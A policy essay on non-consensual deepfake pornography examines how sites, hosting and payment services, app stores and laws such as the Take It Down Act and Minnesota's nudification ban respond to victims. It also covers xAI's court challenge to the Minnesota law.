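The paper concludes that the closure and the law mostly moved deepfakes to other sites. This is plausible, but an increase on three surviving sites doesn't show whether the total rose or fell, because the total also depends on what MrDeepfakes lost and on sites outside the study. Better AI tools could also have caused some of the growth. Comparing deepfakes with other pornography controls for changes in overall interest in pornography, but not for a new image generator, which would increase only the AI categories. Website A's early rise suggests that something like this was happening.

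Another problem with Website B's figures is that part of the growth may be AI-generated nudes of people who don't exist. The site's "AI-generated" category held 43,981 posts, more than "Fakes" (10,566) and "Celebrities" (23,688) combined.

The study also tested the effect of an upcoming removal duty, because platforms didn't have to act on requests until May 2026, almost eight months after the data end. The Act's criminal penalties for publishing such images applied from May 2025, but they don't seem to have deterred enough people to reduce activity on these sites.

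### How the sites treat victims

The researchers found no evidence that any of the three sites was taking pictures down. They counted posts, so they could have missed some deletions, but their finding gives victims little reason to expect a reply. The sites' rules differ more than their observed responses to complaints.

Website A allows fakes only of adults who meet its tests of fame, so a private person could point to a rule that the post breaks, but a famous actress could not. 4chan has minimal moderation. Its threads disappear after a short time, but outside archives copy them. The researchers got their 4chan data from one of these archives, so a woman who persuaded 4chan to delete a post might still find it there.

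All three sites fall under Britain's Online Safety Act if British people use them, and Ofcom has sent formal demands for information to 4chan and Website B. In October 2025 it fined 4chan £20,000 for failing to respond, and 4chan's lawyers said it would not pay. The legal duty was clear, but Ofcom had no obvious way to collect the money from an American company with no British office. The FTC is much better placed to punish 4chan, so if the site starts removing pictures under American law after ignoring Ofcom, the difference will be hard to explain by anything other than legal reach.

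A post on Website A may link to a file stored elsewhere. By its own count, the site has 48.5 million images, videos and links to file-sharing services. If the forum ignores a woman's removal request, she may be able to send one to the company that stores the file, which is more likely to have ordinary customers and a reason to avoid trouble.

### Pressure on supporting services

Even sites that ignore victims need other companies to store their files, connect them to the internet and process their payments. The people who make the pictures also rely on AI models, instructions and apps that somebody hosts. *It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) mapped these resources by analysing 282,154 comments on 4chan and 78,308 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025.

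Reddit mostly carried advertising, including links to 54 commercial "nudify" services, while 4chan users shared the parts needed to make images on their own computers. These included 156 LoRA files, small add-ons that teach an image generator to reproduce a particular thing, here the likenesses of 141 female celebrities. A LoRA file can be made with as few as 20 training pictures.

Removing one of these files helps a victim more than removing one picture, because anyone who has the file can keep making new pictures of her. But the file is not itself an intimate picture, so the Take It Down Act doesn't appear to require platforms to remove it. Medeiros and colleagues criticise existing laws for overlooking the tools and the people who supply them.

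People who answered questions and wrote guides were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a forum user became a creator. The guides didn't necessarily cause these cases, because someone who asks for instructions already wants to make the pictures. Prosecuting the guide writers would be difficult because only 391 of the 4chan users posted under a name, and they wrote about 4% of the comments. Many users knew about the new laws and weren't worried by them.

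Companies that host AI models are easier to reach. Civitai, one of the main public libraries of user-trained image generators, adopted a policy against models of real people's likenesses, and Medeiros and colleagues consider it proof that a host can act effectively. Creators can move the files elsewhere, and the study found them using short-lived file-sharing services and private messaging apps. But beginners who would have used a search box must then know where to look, which is a real obstacle.

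After a mainstream payment processor stopped serving Civitai, the site turned to cryptocurrency payments, one of several workarounds that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro list from earlier research. Other sites have found less scrupulous advertising networks or moved their sales elsewhere. Losing a payment processor therefore rarely closes a site, though the threat of losing one may change its rules.

Withdrawing technical services has had more dramatic effects. When a provider stopped serving MrDeepfakes, every picture on the site went offline at once, which no removal request could have achieved. Users who lose a site often regroup on others, though, and previous studies of bans disagree about whether the total amount of abuse falls. The provider's reasons are unclear, and the site didn't name the company, but the timing suggests that the new law worried it.

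The cost model explains why such companies may comply when the site itself won't. A deepfake site would lose its whole business by removing deepfakes, while a hosting company that drops the site loses one customer, usually a small one. Kreimer's warning about the censorship of marginal websites also applies here, because a host can rarely remove one picture from a customer's site. It must either do nothing or disconnect the whole site, including lawful material.

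App stores have the strongest control over a particular product. Investigators have found more than 100 nudify apps in Apple's and Google's stores, according to research that Medeiros and colleagues cite. Apple can act quickly when a powerful official asks, as its removal of ICEBlock shows. Removing an app advertised for undressing strangers threatens lawful speech much less than removing ICEBlock did. General image editors are harder cases because they can make nudes but have many other uses.

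Search engines can't remove a picture from a site, but they can stop it from appearing when an employer looks up the victim's name. Regular visitors to 4chan could still find it without a search engine.

### Minnesota's ban on nudification tools

Minnesota has tried to stop the pictures from being made at all. Its law took effect on 1 August 2026, after one legislator in the House and none in the Senate voted against it. It forbids companies to let people use a website, app or other service to "nudify" someone, which has a two-part definition:

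- the tool alters or generates an image to show an intimate body part of an identifiable person that the original image didn't show;
- the result is so realistic that a reasonable person would believe the body part belongs to that person.

The attorney general can seek up to $500,000 each time a company breaks the law, more than nine times the FTC's maximum for ignoring a removal request. Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026) notes that victims can also sue. A company can be liable without receiving a complaint or knowing about the picture.

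Testimony to the legislature shows why the state didn't want to rely on removal. One woman said that a friend of more than 20 years had taken a family photo from her private Facebook account and used it to make pornographic images and videos. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. She doesn't know where the pictures are, and a removal request has to say where to find them, so even the most precise notice-and-takedown law couldn't help her until somebody came across one.

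xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment. It accepts that the state has a compelling interest in stopping such images, and says that its own rules already forbid users to nudify real people. Its objections are mostly about drafting. The law has no exception for images with political, artistic, medical or journalistic value, or for people who consent to pictures of themselves. It also covers some images that xAI says contain no nudity, and makes a company liable however good its safeguards are.

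Minnesota answers that the law regulates a tool and leaves people free to express the same ideas in other ways, such as by taking nude pictures of themselves. The law also exempts images that need substantial human skill, such as those made by hand in Photoshop. xAI says that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and made over 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for child abuse material, which it offers as evidence of enforcement. The state argues that these figures show enforcement after the fact is not enough.

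Arguments over two examples show where the definition is uncertain. The first is swimwear. The state says the law covers a picture of a fully dressed person that has been altered to show them in a Speedo. That reading would cover many of the Grok pictures that federal law probably misses, but it might also apply to a shop that lets customers see themselves in swimwear.

In the second example, xAI asked about a satirical picture of a male politician as a shirtless strongman. The state gives two answers that are hard to reconcile. It says the picture is acceptable if somebody makes it without an automatic tool, which implies that Grok may not make it. It also says the law fully exempts satire, because nobody could reasonably take satire for fact. But a photorealistic picture of a politician's bare chest can look real even when the caption makes the joke obvious, and the law's test covers only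 whether people would believe the body part is real, not whether they would believe the scene.

A company can comply with a removal request by deleting the picture it names, but to comply with Minnesota's law, xAI has to design a filter that recognises prohibited pictures before users ask for them. If the company can't tell which pictures the law covers and each mistake could cost $500,000, its safest choice is to disable far more than the law requires. More specific wording, such as a list of exceptions, would reduce that risk but would also show users how to get around the filter, since anyone could tell Grok that a picture was satire or that the woman had agreed.

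The courts haven't yet ruled on any of this. On 31 July and again on 4 September, a federal judge refused to suspend Minnesota's nudify ban, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months after the law was signed and hadn't shown irreparable harm. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, he didn't discuss whether the law was constitutional. The US Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*), although the FTC had threatened the makers of nudify tools with legal action only three months earlier.

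On 2 October an appeals court put Minnesota's law against "nudified" photos on hold while xAI appeals. MPR News (2026) gives the history in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law*. The one-sentence order gave no reasons, so it reveals little about which of xAI's arguments convinced the judges. The law appears to have still been on hold in early December. It would be worth checking whether xAI has restored the features it removed in Minnesota, because if it has, the threat of fines was probably what had kept them off.

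Kosseff (2026), in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, expects the appeal to depend on what a company must know before a state can punish it. The judges could require the state to prove that xAI knew about unlawful pictures or was reckless about them. Under that rule, Minnesota could still act against an app that advertises its ability to undress people. But it would need evidence of what the company knew to act against a general tool such as Grok, and the simplest evidence is a complaint from a victim who has already found the picture.
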